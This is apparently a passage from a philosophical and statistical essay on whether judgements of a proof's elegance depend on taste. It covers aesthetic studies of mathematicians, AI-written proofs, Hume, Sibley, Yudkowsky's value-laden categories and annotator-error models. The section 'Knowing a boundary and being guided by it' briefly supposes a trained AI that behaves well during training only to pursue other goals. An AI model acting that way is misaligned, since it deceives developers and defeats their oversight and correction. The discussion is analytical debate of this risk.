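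The list did not include "elegant", and some of the words it did include, such as "profound", are high praise. Someone could call the proof elegant and still give it only 4 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 12, by rating "ingenious" and "striking" moderately accurate, "inspired" neutral and "profound" very inaccurate. So the low scores don't show that most mathematicians find Kelly's proof inelegant. The wide spread is better evidence of disagreement, because the scores would have been close together if everyone had found the proof clever but not profound.

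Reputation affects the ratings too. Inglis and Aberdein (2020), in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, repeated the study with 203 mathematicians and told half of them where the proof came from. Pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof more highly than those who didn't, but applied mathematicians showed no such difference. Erdős worked mainly in pure mathematics, so his Book may mean less to applied mathematicians. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the pure mathematicians came to like the proof more or just became reluctant to criticise it.

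### Choosing between pairs

In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (2023), Sa, Alcock and colleagues found much more agreement when they asked people to compare equations. They took 20 of the equations Zeki and colleagues had used and recruited 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics undergraduates. Each participant saw 20 random pairs and chose the more beautiful equation in each. The researchers then used a statistical model to score every equation from each group's choices.

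To measure agreement within a group, they repeatedly drew two sets of 12 people from it and compared the two sets' scores. The average correlation was about 0.72 for both groups of mathematicians and 0.70 for the undergraduates. Agreement between the groups was at least as strong, with the British mathematicians' scores correlating at 0.85 with the Chinese mathematicians' and at 0.78 with the undergraduates'. All three groups ranked Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first.

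There were exceptions. British mathematicians ranked the fact that eˣ is its own derivative fifth, but Chinese mathematicians ranked it sixteenth. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem, which relates the curvature of a surface to its overall shape, came ninth among British mathematicians and eighteenth among undergraduates. The undergraduates may not have known enough about it to see its appeal.

Shorter equations tended to score higher. Among British mathematicians, an equation with ten extra characters scored 0.89 lower on average, nearly a quarter of the whole range. The undergraduates showed a similar pattern, and the Chinese mathematicians showed a weaker one that was not statistically significant. This gives some support to Hardy's idea that economy matters, but a shared liking for short equations would produce the same result. Familiarity could also explain part of the agreement, because several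 of the equations are famous and the study did not measure which ones each participant knew.

Equations are simpler than proofs, so Sa and colleagues ran a second study with eight proofs, five of them from *Proofs from the Book*. Thirty-one British mathematicians made eight comparisons each. The correlation between halves of the group was 0.64, a little lower than for equations. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes came first, and an algebraic proof of an inequality about polynomials came last. The study included no Chinese mathematicians or undergraduates, so the evidence for agreement across cultures and levels of training comes only from equations.

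### Laypeople, paintings and music

Johnson and Steinerberger looked for agreement among people who are not mathematicians. In their first study, about 230 Americans recruited online read four short arguments, including one that sums whole numbers by the same pairing trick as argument A. They rated how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings. This task avoids asking people directly about beauty. If the participants had no shared impressions of the arguments, their answers should have been random.

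People's rankings of the 16 argument–painting pairs agreed more than chance would predict. Johnson and Steinerberger compared each person's ranking with the average ranking of everyone else, and found a positive correlation for 156 people and a negative one for 77. The median correlation was only 0.22, so most people agreed rather weakly with the rest. When piano music replaced the paintings, the median fell to 0.09, which was still better than chance.

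The paper also reports a much more impressive number for the paintings, a reliability coefficient (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.93. The two numbers are compatible because alpha measures the stability of the group's average, which increases with the number of raters. If N raters correlate with one another at r on average, alpha is roughly Nr/(1 + (N − 1)r). With 230 raters, an r just over 0.05 is enough for an alpha of 0.93.

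In a third study, participants rated the beauty of the arguments directly, along with nine other qualities. Elegance was by far the strongest predictor of beauty, with a coefficient of 0.68, compared with 0.10 for profundity, the next strongest. For participants with some higher mathematics, profundity and clarity also mattered, while the others relied almost entirely on elegance. Inglis, whose own work had led him to expect unstable judgements, told Scientific American that he found the paper's results counterintuitive but very persuasive.

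### How the results could fit together

Sa and colleagues suggest that mathematicians may agree about which objects are more beautiful but use rating scales differently. Suppose Nadia gives Euclid's proof 18 out of 20, Kelly's proof 14 and a third proof 10, while Tom gives them 13, 9 and 5. They would choose the same proof as more beautiful in every pair. But if a researcher showed them only Kelly's proof, Nadia would score it above the midpoint and Tom below, and they would appear to disagree.

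Part of their original argument might be that people who rank proofs identically can still disagree, as a matter of taste, about whether Kelly's proof is elegant. Similarly, people can agree about which of two women is taller but disagree about whether she is tall, because they draw the line in different places. "Kelly's proof is elegant" also needs such a line, but "Euclid's proof is more elegant than Kelly's" does not.

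Differences in how people used the scale probably don't explain all of the disagreement, though. They could explain the 36 mathematicians who gave Kelly's proof low scores all round, since those mathematicians may just have been severe markers. They are a weaker explanation for the 25 who thought the proof useful but not beautiful, unless people can mark beauty severely and usefulness generously. Kelly's is also only one proof, and it may divide opinion more than most. People could disagree sharply about it and still agree about Euclid's.

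The agreement in the comparison studies is also less complete than the correlation of 0.85 might suggest, because that correlation is between the averages of two groups, and averaging hides differences between individuals, as it did with the paintings. People whose own judgments vary can't be expected to agree perfectly with each other. The mathematicians in the study by Zeki and colleagues rated the same equations again two or three weeks later, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61, although a coarser scale the second time may have lowered the figure. The best test would be to have the same mathematicians both rate and compare the same proofs, and Sa and colleagues recommend work of this kind.

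### Preference-dependent does not mean idiosyncratic

These studies make it unlikely that each mathematician's taste is unrelated to anyone else's. But beauty can still depend on taste when people's tastes are similar. Nearly everyone likes sugar, but how nice it tastes still depends on our preferences, which would change if our tongues and brains were different. In the same way, g(x, θ) can give similar answers for most mathematicians because their preferences are similar. They may have picked up the same tastes in training, or people in general may enjoy surprise and economy.

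Sa and colleagues say that agreement gives no reason to reject the view that mathematical beauty is objective, but doesn't establish it either. In a doctoral thesis, Sa reports that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what makes them so. This disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to define beauty by a list of features, though less of one if people share many of their reactions and explain them differently afterwards.

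The 31 British mathematicians could correct someone who expected them to choose the polynomial inequality over Euclid's proof, but they couldn't show that a mathematician who prefers the inequality has made a mistake.

### A correct proof that repelled an expert

In early 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues set AI systems ten research questions in *First Proof*, having found the answers but not published them. Nikhil Srivastava, a member of the team, contributed the fourth question and later gave a public lecture, "The Uncanny Valley of Proof", about an AI-generated answer to it. The physicist Orzel, who attended the lecture, reports in *Beauty Is a Trap?* that Srivastava accepted the proof as correct but described his reaction with words including "repulsed". OpenAI had published an attempt at this question by its models, but Orzel doesn't say whose system wrote the proof in the lecture.

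Srivastava and his students had their own proof, which makes one large jump by restating the problem in terms of a different kind of object. The rest follows with what Orzel calls an "inevitable" logic. Each step in the AI's proof was valid and reasonable, but Srivastava could see no overall story, and he responded to many of the steps with "Yes, you can do that, but why?"

Here an expert followed a proof and accepted it but disliked it, so his verdicts on its validity and its beauty differ. However, he is only one judge, and he was comparing the proof with his own. His question "but why?" could be as much a request for explanation as a complaint about style, and Rota would have understood it that way.

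Mathematicians have made a different complaint about OpenAI's much longer proof on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, announced in September 2026. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), they believe that the 166-page manuscript is technically correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. A better exposition might help Maynard learn more from the proof, whereas Srivastava had already understood the one he disliked.

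Srivastava found another AI proof more pleasing than the answer to his own question, because its steps made sense as a story. Orzel is fairly sure that the example in the lecture was the solution to number 1196 in a collection of more than 1,000 problems left by Erdős. Nature reports that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, solved it using ChatGPT. As Srivastava told it, there are two obvious ways to begin, and mathematicians are drawn to the one that allows some clever tricks early on. The successful proof began the other way and worked through difficult but unglamorous techniques. Orzel wonders whether a taste for elegance sometimes keeps mathematicians from finding proofs. In this case, a taste for attractive techniques led them away from the right opening, but Srivastava still enjoyed the finished proof.

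## Judgements that need both understanding and preference

Srivastava disliked the AI's proof because it lacked an overall story, and he had to follow the proof to notice that. Someone unfamiliar with the subject could have disliked the notation, but couldn't have noticed the missing story. His verdict depended on his preferences and also took a great deal of understanding. How much understanding a judgement takes is therefore separate from whether the right answer varies with preferences.

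| | Right answer does not vary with preferences | Right answer varies with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes little understanding** | Number of words in an essay | Favourite ice-cream flavour |
| **Takes much understanding** | Validity of a proof | Elegance of a proof |

A child can count the words in an essay. Someone has to choose whether "ice-cream" counts as one word or two, but after that the total doesn't depend on what anyone likes. The child can also say which ice cream she likes best. She needs access to the flavours so that she can taste them, but learning how people make ice cream wouldn't help her choose. The rows are two ends of a scale, since some proofs are much easier to follow than others.

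### Being wrong about one's own taste

Let h(x) be the features a reader would notice in a proof x if she understood it completely, such as a single idea behind it or a method that works elsewhere. Her verdict would then depend on those features and her preferences θ, so we can write it as g(x, θ) = v(h(x), θ). A reader with understanding u perceives the features hᵤ(x), which may leave out some that the proof has and include others that it doesn't. Her actual verdict is v(hᵤ(x), θ), which can differ from g(x, θ).

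For example, the imaginary reader who misread "suppose" in argument B might well call it ugly. But if he values methods that carry over to other problems, he would like B once he had read it properly. We can then tell him he is wrong about its elegance by his own standard, without appealing to anyone else's taste.

Someone who cannot follow a proof at all has no informed view of its elegance. She can repeat what an expert told her, or say that the proof looks short, but she isn't responding to the features that would matter to her if she understood it. Kinnear and Inglis's near-zero correlations are compatible with this, since one student who understands a proof may admire it while another finds it contrived.

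### Hume's qualified critics

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume tried to explain how some people can judge beauty better than others even though taste is a matter of feeling. He agreed with the sceptical view that beauty belongs to feeling, but denied its claim that every taste is equally right. He thought that ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton was as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. His remark that beauty is no quality in things themselves comes from his statement of the sceptical view.

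Hume's standard is the joint verdict of critics who meet five conditions:

- good sense, which lets a critic see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose
- delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient, however faint
- practice in the particular art
- comparison of many works of different kinds and quality
- freedom from prejudice, which includes taking up the point of view of the audience the author had in mind

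Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other also says it is good but tastes iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key proves that the kinsmen noticed something the others missed, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. A drinker who enjoys leathery wine could accept their report and still reject their verdict. In the notation above, delicacy improves hᵤ(x) but doesn't determine θ, and the same is true of good sense. Hume says that a person who cannot take in and compare all the parts of a great work will miss its beauties and its faults, which is very close to what happens to a reader lost in a proof.

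Hume could mostly ignore θ because he thought the principles of taste were nearly the same in everyone. If so, most disagreement comes from defects in the judges. He also held that whether someone has practice or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence like any other. So on his view, we can recognise good critics without relying on whether they like good art.

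Hume did allow that two qualified critics may still differ because of temperament or the customs of their time and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One critic may enjoy a concise style and another a rich one. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says no standard can decide between them. Nadia and Tom could be such a pair, and their disagreement would then be faultless.

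So Hume's standard ranks some works and leaves others unranked. On one reading of "joint verdict", x is better than y if every qualified critic prefers x. Milton is then better than Ogilby, but neither Ovid nor Horace is better than the other. A majority vote would not reliably rank them. Suppose a reader aged twenty ranks the three authors Ovid, Horace, Tacitus, one aged forty ranks them Horace, Tacitus, Ovid, and one aged fifty ranks them Tacitus, Ovid, Horace. Two out of three then prefer Ovid to Horace, two prefer Horace to Tacitus, and two prefer Tacitus to Ovid.

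### Taste as noticing

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher of art Frank Sibley (1959) treats taste as an ability to notice things, rather than as personal liking. He considers words such as "delicate", "balanced" and "elegant". People with good eyesight and normal intelligence can fail to see that a vase is delicate. The vase is delicate because of features anyone can see, such as its pale colour and gentle curve, but no list of those features guarantees that it is delicate.

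He contrasts this with "intelligent". If someone masters facts quickly, solves hard mathematical problems and plays excellent chess, at some point we can no longer deny that he is intelligent. Descriptions can't establish that an aesthetic word applies in this way, because a vase that is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled may still be insipid. They can only rule aesthetic words out. For example, a painting made up entirely of pale blue and grey bars cannot be garish.

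Sibley also imagines a man without any sensitivity who works out rules for when people say "delicate". He is often right, but a small change in the object can make his rules fail, and when he calls a vase delicate he is guessing, without seeing that it is. If Sibley is right, a rubric (a list of written criteria for scoring a piece of work) would fail to capture delicacy even if everyone had the same preferences.

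This would move "elegant" towards the validity cell of the table, since noticing elegance would take a trained eye but no particular preference. But calling something elegant probably involves more than noticing. Sibley says that nearly the same visible features go with "delicate" and with "insipid" or "anaemic". Suppose two experienced critics look at a pale vase, and one calls it delicate and the other insipid. Sibley could say that one of them has missed something, and he notes that critics often change people's minds by pointing to a line or a colour. When that fails, however, there is no further evidence to show which critic is right. It seems at least as likely that both have noticed the same features and only one of them likes the vase.

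Sibley (2001), in *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, makes room for liking by separating aesthetic judgements from verdicts, which he regards as purely evaluative. A critic could then agree that a vase is delicate and still think it a poor vase. But "insipid" already sounds like a complaint, so using some words involves both noticing a quality and evaluating it.

### What people would want if they knew more

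Other philosophers start with preferences and add understanding. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He says this raises five questions: what valuing is, what sorts of things can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence is necessary or contingent.

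The theory is subjective because it analyses value in terms of people's attitudes. It still allows people to be wrong about value, since what they value now may not be what they would value under ideal conditions. On the test in which preferences change and the object stays the same, Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, though it does not quite imply this.

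Peter Railton similarly holds that what is good for a particular person is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full information and reasoned well. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want water, so water is better for him.

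These theories account for the reader who misread argument B, because he would like it if he had better information. But they have the same problem with Nadia and Tom as the response-dependence formula, because full information removes only the disagreements that come from ignorance.

### When learning changes the taste

A more serious difficulty is that acquiring information can change what a person values, while Railton and Lewis need ideal conditions to reveal what she really values. Hume's fourth condition is an example. He says that the crudest painting would delight someone who had never seen better, but a person used to the best work finds it painful to look at. The experienced viewer may notice clumsy drawing that the novice missed, or she may notice nothing new but have come to expect more from paintings.

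Information can also change people's judgement of an object without improving their understanding of it. The pure mathematicians in Inglis and Aberdein's study rated Kelly's proof more highly when they knew its source, but that information concerns the proof's reputation. Anyone who appeals to fully informed preferences has to say whether the informed judge should know the source.

The order of learning may matter too. Suppose Tom could study geometry for a year and then combinatorics for a year, or the reverse. He would end up knowing the same things either way. But if the subject he meets first shapes his taste, he may love Kelly's use of distance after one order and dislike it after the other. The question of what Tom would prefer if he knew all this would then have two answers, and more information would not settle which one to use.

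Asking what a person now sees in a proof can sometimes show whether their understanding or their taste has changed. If Tom says, "I hadn't realised that the same trick proves three other theorems," and he has always valued such tricks, he has learned something about the proof and his taste has stayed the same. If he can point to nothing new but enjoys the proof more, his taste has probably changed. In many real cases both change, because the course that shows a student what a method can do also teaches her to admire it.

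Murphy (1999) argues that if a person's well-being consists in the fulfilment of her desires, the desires that count should be the ones she has, not those she would have if she were better informed. Lonnie's case fits this view even though he wants milk. He wants it because he wants to feel better, and that existing desire is a reason to give him water. Likewise, the reader of argument B already values methods that transfer, and his mistake was about the argument. In both cases we can correct the person's understanding and leave his preferences alone, so we don't have to ask what a transformed version of him would want. This will not help where a person can't come to understand the object without being changed by it, as may often be the case with music or advanced mathematics.

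### Words that describe and evaluate

People often praise a proof by calling it rigorous or clear, which both describes the proof and expresses approval. Following Bernard Williams, philosophers call such words thick and contrast them with thin words such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate with little description. "Cruel" is a standard example of a thick word, because a bad act must involve something like a readiness to cause suffering to count as cruel.

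The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* covers a long dispute over whether words that both describe and evaluate have separate parts of their meaning for each. If they do, we may be able to check the descriptive part without knowing what anyone values.

R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn think the descriptive and evaluative parts of these judgements are separate. Philippa Foot had argued that anyone who admits an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must admit it is rude, and so must condemn it. An argument modelled on Hare's reply applies the same reasoning to "lewd". Anyone who admits an act is an overt sexual display would have to admit it is lewd, and therefore bad in some way. But plenty of people accept the description and see nothing to condemn, so the condemnation must not be part of the description.

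Blackburn adds that the evaluation can change while the description stays the same. "Frugal" is usually praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to entertain guests. A speaker may likewise be disappointed to hear that her talk to schoolchildren was "rigorous". He also thinks that we need to separate description from evaluation to criticise people's attitudes. When people call a grown woman cute, he says, they are admiring or envying an infantile, unthreatening manner. To object, we have to identify that manner and deny that it deserves admiration.

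John McDowell and Hilary Putnam deny that we can always separate a word's description from its evaluation. Suppose "cruel" consisted of an expression of disapproval and a value-free description that fits exactly the acts people call cruel. Then an outsider could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases without grasping the disapproval. McDowell argues that there is no such description, because to predict how people will extend the word, she has to understand what they find bad about the acts they already call cruel, even if she doesn't find it bad herself.

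Putnam points out that surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics but were not usually cruel. He adds that someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person to waste their talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. One could try to repair D by excluding pain that benefits the sufferer, but the description would no longer be value-free, because "benefits" is an evaluative word.

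Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka defend separation without relying on D. On their analysis, someone who calls a distribution "just" says that it is good and that certain features of how it shares things out make it good, without listing those features. The description and the evaluation are distinct parts of the word's meaning. The outsider still can't predict which distributions people will call just, because she doesn't know which features they think make a distribution good. So McDowell can be right about the outsider even if Hare and Blackburn are right that the parts are distinct.

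Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that philosophers who deny separation are committed to the claim that evaluative concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the things such a concept applies to have no unifying similarity that can be stated in value-free terms. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, replies that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain this. For example, it is also hard to say what all games have in common, even though "game" is not an evaluative term.

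Someone who wants to check whether an act is cruel mainly needs to know whether a description alone can identify cruel acts. If it can't, she also needs to know what people value, and it makes little practical difference whether the meaning of "cruel" separates into a description and an evaluation. "Rigorous" is probably easier to check by description. A proof assistant accepts only proofs without gaps, so it comes close to checking the descriptive part of "rigorous", though it can't check whether so much rigour suits the audience.

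### Value-laden categories

A machine that has to apply such words is an extreme case of McDowell's outsider. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes its problem in *Value-laden*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). He calls a category value-laden if an agent could not reliably find its boundary without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires.

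Suppose we ask an AI to cure cancer without any important side effects. One drug raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which probably doesn't matter much. Another raises serotonin by 5% and changes the patient's emotional state, which most people would consider important. Both changes are 5%, and even a complete description of the chemistry wouldn't show which one is important. A drug changes many variables, and the important ones are those that affect how good we think the outcome is. Other agents could care about any other set of variables, so the AI can't work out which ones we care about from the variables themselves.

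Yudkowsky suggests that "poison", although it looks more like a chemical term, means something like a substance whose effects on a person are bad. Anyone who studies the body closely enough can find out what those effects are. But he notes that people could disagree about whether vodka is a poison, and two toxicologists might do so even if they agreed about everything it does to the liver. An AI could likewise predict the effects perfectly without having any reason to avoid them.

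In his third example, programmers use cases to teach an AI the category "person". They tell it that rocks and shoes are not people, that cats are not people though people sometimes value them, and that Alice, Bob and Carol are people. They also tell it to ask about chimpanzees and dolphins. Nobody thinks to include a brain frozen after death in the hope of later revival. By most physical measures, the frozen brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so the simplest rule that fits the training cases will probably exclude it. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who wants to avoid harming thinking beings should presume that the brain is a person until there is proof otherwise, because it might be revived. The possibility of revival played no part in any of the training cases.

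These examples explain why he thinks better prediction alone would not produce the boundary we want. An AI that gets better at predicting chemistry will form whatever concepts help it predict, such as "thyroid" and "serotonin", but nothing in that task rewards it for drawing a boundary around the effects that people mind. Even with excellent chemical concepts, that boundary may be long and irregular and take a lot of information to describe. People underestimate this because the boundary is already built into them, so "important side effect" seems like a simple idea.

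To get around this problem, he suggests using a broader category that doesn't depend on values. We could ask the AI to minimise all side effects and to check with a human operator about any that remain. "Any effect" should be easier to specify than "any effect we care about", just as "every possible book" takes less information to specify than one particular book. The drawback is that the AI will also try to avoid harmless changes, and the operator will have to review some of them.

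### Knowing a boundary and being guided by it

The strongest reply to this account is based on language models. They learn by predicting human text, which contains a lot of information about what people care about. A model with a poor idea of which side effects matter would be worse at predicting what patients and doctors write about them. Predicting text therefore pushes the model towards the human boundary, whereas predicting blood chemistry does not. When asked which of the two 5% changes matters more, a current model will usually pick the serotonin change and explain why. It may have seen this example, which has been online for years, but models also handle many everyday cases that nobody has written up.

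This reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky's definition, because the models did need information about human goals and got it from the text. But his account also led people to expect that the boundary would be hard to learn, and that now looks wrong for ordinary cases. Cases like the frozen brain are less certain. A model can repeat what people have already written about such brains, but people may not have worked out what they think about a new case.

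Defenders of Yudkowsky's view answer that a system can know where the boundary lies without being guided by it. Philosophers had already drawn a similar distinction for people. In Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith uses an example from Foot to separate recognising a norm from embracing it. Etiquette requires a person who gets a letter written in the third person to reply in the third person. Someone can know this rule and have no desire to follow it.

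The defenders also think training corrects beliefs more dependably than it corrects goals. Faulty reasoning about chemistry tends to cause errors in other subjects, so there are many chances to catch it. But a system that knows what people object to and doesn't care will make predictions as good as those of a system that does care. It may also behave well throughout training if it expects this to help it get something else it wants.

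Critics respond that developers choose what to reward, so they can penalise a bad choice just as they penalise a false statement. As the system improves, the corrections can become finer. A system that has learned never to lie, for instance, can then learn the cases in which a lie would protect someone. This seems right when the developers can recognise a bad choice. It is less reassuring when the system makes bad choices they can't detect, or behaves well for reasons they don't know.

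How much this matters depends on the system's job. A system that only labels side effects for a doctor needs to know the boundary and report it honestly, while one that chooses the treatment also has to act on it. Similarly, someone who knows the rule about third-person letters could mark an etiquette exam without error and still answer his own letters in the first person.

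## What disagreement among judges does and does not show

A judge's verdict on a piece of work depends on both what she understands and what she likes. Disagreement among experts therefore does not prove that the matter is one of taste, and agreement does not prove that there is a right answer, though people often draw both conclusions.

Experts can disagree about whether a proof is valid. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki released a very long proposed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued in 2018 that one step fails, and Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood it. Neither side treats this as a matter of taste. The mathematicians who disagreed about the calculus argument are a less clear example, since they may have wanted different amounts of detail.

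People can also agree about something that depends on preference, as mathematicians largely do when they compare famous equations. And a whole group can share an error, as mathematicians did when they accepted Kempe's flawed proof. Inglis and Aberdein find it implausible that a proof could lack beauty if most mathematicians find it beautiful. They seem right, unless those mathematicians have misread the proof.

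### Sixty votes to forty

Suppose 100 judges answer a yes-or-no question about one proof, and 60 say yes. Here are two explanations.

In Model 1, the right answer is yes, and each judge independently has a 60% chance of finding it. The question might be whether the proof is valid. In Model 2, the question is whether the proof is elegant, and the judges come from a large population with two kinds of taste. The proof is elegant by the taste of 60% of these people and inelegant by the taste of the other 40%, and all of them report their own taste accurately. Both models give the same probability of k yes votes:

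P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 100. For k = 60 the probability is about 8%, higher than for any other k. So the vote gives no reason to prefer either model. It fits a third model equally well, in which the right answer is no and the judges are right 40% of the time.

If judges are asked whether a proof is valid, the question helps make clear what they should look for. But if they are asked which of two essays is better, some may look for mistakes and others for a style they enjoy, because "better" can mean either.

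What we can conclude from the vote depends on which model is true. In Model 1, if we know that the judges are right 60% of the time and we have no other evidence, the odds that yes is correct are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. In Model 2, the 60 votes only let us estimate how many people have each taste.

### What more data would show

We could ask the same judges again once they have forgotten their answers. If Model 1's judges make fresh errors each time, we expect 36 of the 60 to repeat their yes and 16 of the 40 to repeat their no, so 52 give the same answer twice. In Model 2, all 100 do. Real judges fit neither model exactly, because tastes waver and someone who misunderstands induction will probably make the same mistake next month. We can therefore use repetition to identify careless slips, but we can't use it to distinguish a lasting misunderstanding from a taste.

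We learn more by asking about many proofs. In Model 1, any two judges agree on about 52% of the proofs. In Model 2, judges with the same taste always agree, while judges with different tastes agree only on proofs where their tastes happen to coincide, so a table of agreement between every pair of judges would show two blocks. But two blocks could also appear if 40 of the judges had the same bad teacher and all learned to accept examples as proof.

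We can also find judges of known skill by testing people on similar questions whose answers we have established some other way. If we put the original question to 100 people who score 95% on such a test, Model 1 predicts about 95 yes votes. Model 2 predicts about 60 again, if taste is unrelated to skill. But the two may be related, because the training that makes people skilled can also give them similar tastes.

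Finally, we could try to change the judges' minds. Suppose we explain a difficult step, and 38 of the 40 who said no switch to yes while nobody moves the other way. Model 1 easily accounts for this, but an eloquent admirer might change as many minds about whether a proof is elegant. It would be better to give half the judges the best case for yes and the other half the best case for no, then ask anyone who switched whether they noticed something new. If nobody switches, the question may still have a right answer, since people can be stubborn or fail to follow the explanation.

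### A hidden answer and an error rate for each judge

Model 1 is a simple case of a model from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for combining conflicting information in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. The method estimates the answers and each observer's error rates together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) compares the true answer to a signal sent through several noisy channels, one for each judge.

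Let q(k) be the proportion of items whose true label is k. Let eⱼ(l | k) be the probability that judge j gives the label l to an item whose true label is k. A judge can therefore have a different error rate for each kind of item. For example, she might accept nearly every valid proof and also a third of the invalid ones. If judge j gives item i the label yᵢⱼ, the likelihood of all the labels on item i is

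Lᵢ = Σₖ q(k) × Πⱼ eⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

To compute Lᵢ, we multiply the frequency of each possible true label by the probability that each judge would respond to it as she did, then add up the results for all the labels. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of the Lᵢ. To maximise it, a computer can start from the majority's labels, use them to estimate the judges' error rates, use those rates to improve the labels, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

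The result can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, category 1 contains 20% of the items and category 2 the rest. Two judges put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. The first two would give label 1 to 75% and 65% of the items that belong in category 1, but also to 40% and 30% of those that don't. The third is more accurate. He gives label 2 to 80% of the items in category 2 and to only 10% of those in category 1. The two products are

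- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

so the probability of category 1 is only 11%. Even if the categories were equally common, it would be 34%.

Passonneau and Carpenter also argue that agreement is a poor measure of label quality. Two judges who always give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions agree perfectly. Accurate judges can also agree only slightly more than chance would predict if nearly all the items have the same label. For example, if 95% of a set of proofs are valid and two judges are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of the proofs. Two people who said "valid" at random, but as often as these judges do, would agree on 76%.

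They then applied the model to sentences in which annotators had labelled the meaning of one of 45 words, with up to 25 labels per sentence. It gave most sentences a label with high confidence, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. This result is useful if each word has one correct meaning in its sentence, but the model assumes this, so its confidence isn't evidence for it.

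The model also assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. That is often false. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of texts in which annotators tended to overlook the same difficult names, and readers of a proof would likewise tend to miss the same tempting mistake.

Researchers now use the method on AI judges too. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine the labels of two language models. Two judges alone don't provide enough information, because with two categories their answers give three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns (how common the categories are, and two error rates for each judge). The study supplied the missing information by starting from 400 human labels and assuming in advance that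 the judges were more likely to be right than wrong.

Someone could fit the same model to tastes without noticing anything odd. Suppose Model 2's judges assess many proofs, and the two groups' tastes coincide on half of them. In the best fit, the taste of the 60 will probably count as the truth. The other 40 match it only half the time, so their judgments will get no weight, as if they were tossing coins. Their perfect agreement with one another reveals the mistake, because people tossing coins would often disagree.

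### One answer key or several

Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed cultural consensus theory in the 1980s for anthropologists, who often ask people about their culture without knowing the answers themselves. They might ask which illnesses people in a town regard as contagious. The theory assumes that the same answer key applies to everyone and that people differ in how much of it they know.

Let Dⱼ be the probability that person j knows the answer to a question, and suppose that she guesses when she doesn't know it. She then answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability (1 + Dⱼ)/2. If two people agree on a proportion M of the questions, then 2M − 1 equals the product of their Ds. With three people, the rates of agreement between each pair are enough to work out how much each person knows.

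For example, suppose Ann and Bob agree on 74% of the questions, Ann and Cat on 58%, and Bob and Cat on 56%. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ann's D squared is 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, so her D is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which needs no answer key, gives 80% for Bob and 60% for Cat. But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. If we take the negative roots, the three are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, and the correct answer to every question is reversed. The theory excludes this by assuming that nobody does worse than chance.

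With more people, researchers can test whether there is only one key. If there is, a single factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement, and by a common rule of thumb, it should be at least three times as large as the next factor. But passing the test doesn't show that the key is true. A town where everyone believes that cold weather causes colds would pass, and so could a town where everyone likes the same songs.

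If the test fails, a mixture model may fit better. It assumes that each judge belongs to a hidden group, and that each group has its own probability of saying yes to each item. Let w(g) be the proportion of judges in group g and t(yᵢⱼ | g, i) the probability that a member of that group gives item i the answer that judge j gave. The likelihood of all of judge j's answers is

Lⱼ = Σ_g w(g) × Πᵢ t(yᵢⱼ | g, i)

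This is Dawid and Skene's formula with the judges and items swapped, so the hidden label belongs to the judge instead of the item. Nothing in either formula determines whether the hidden label is a truth or a taste. A group in the mixture could be people who love short proofs, people who make the same mistake, or applied mathematicians who expect less detail. Inglis and Aberdein found three groups of mathematicians using a different clustering method, but they used ratings of only one proof, so we don't know whether the same people would group together on another.

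### What a majority vote means

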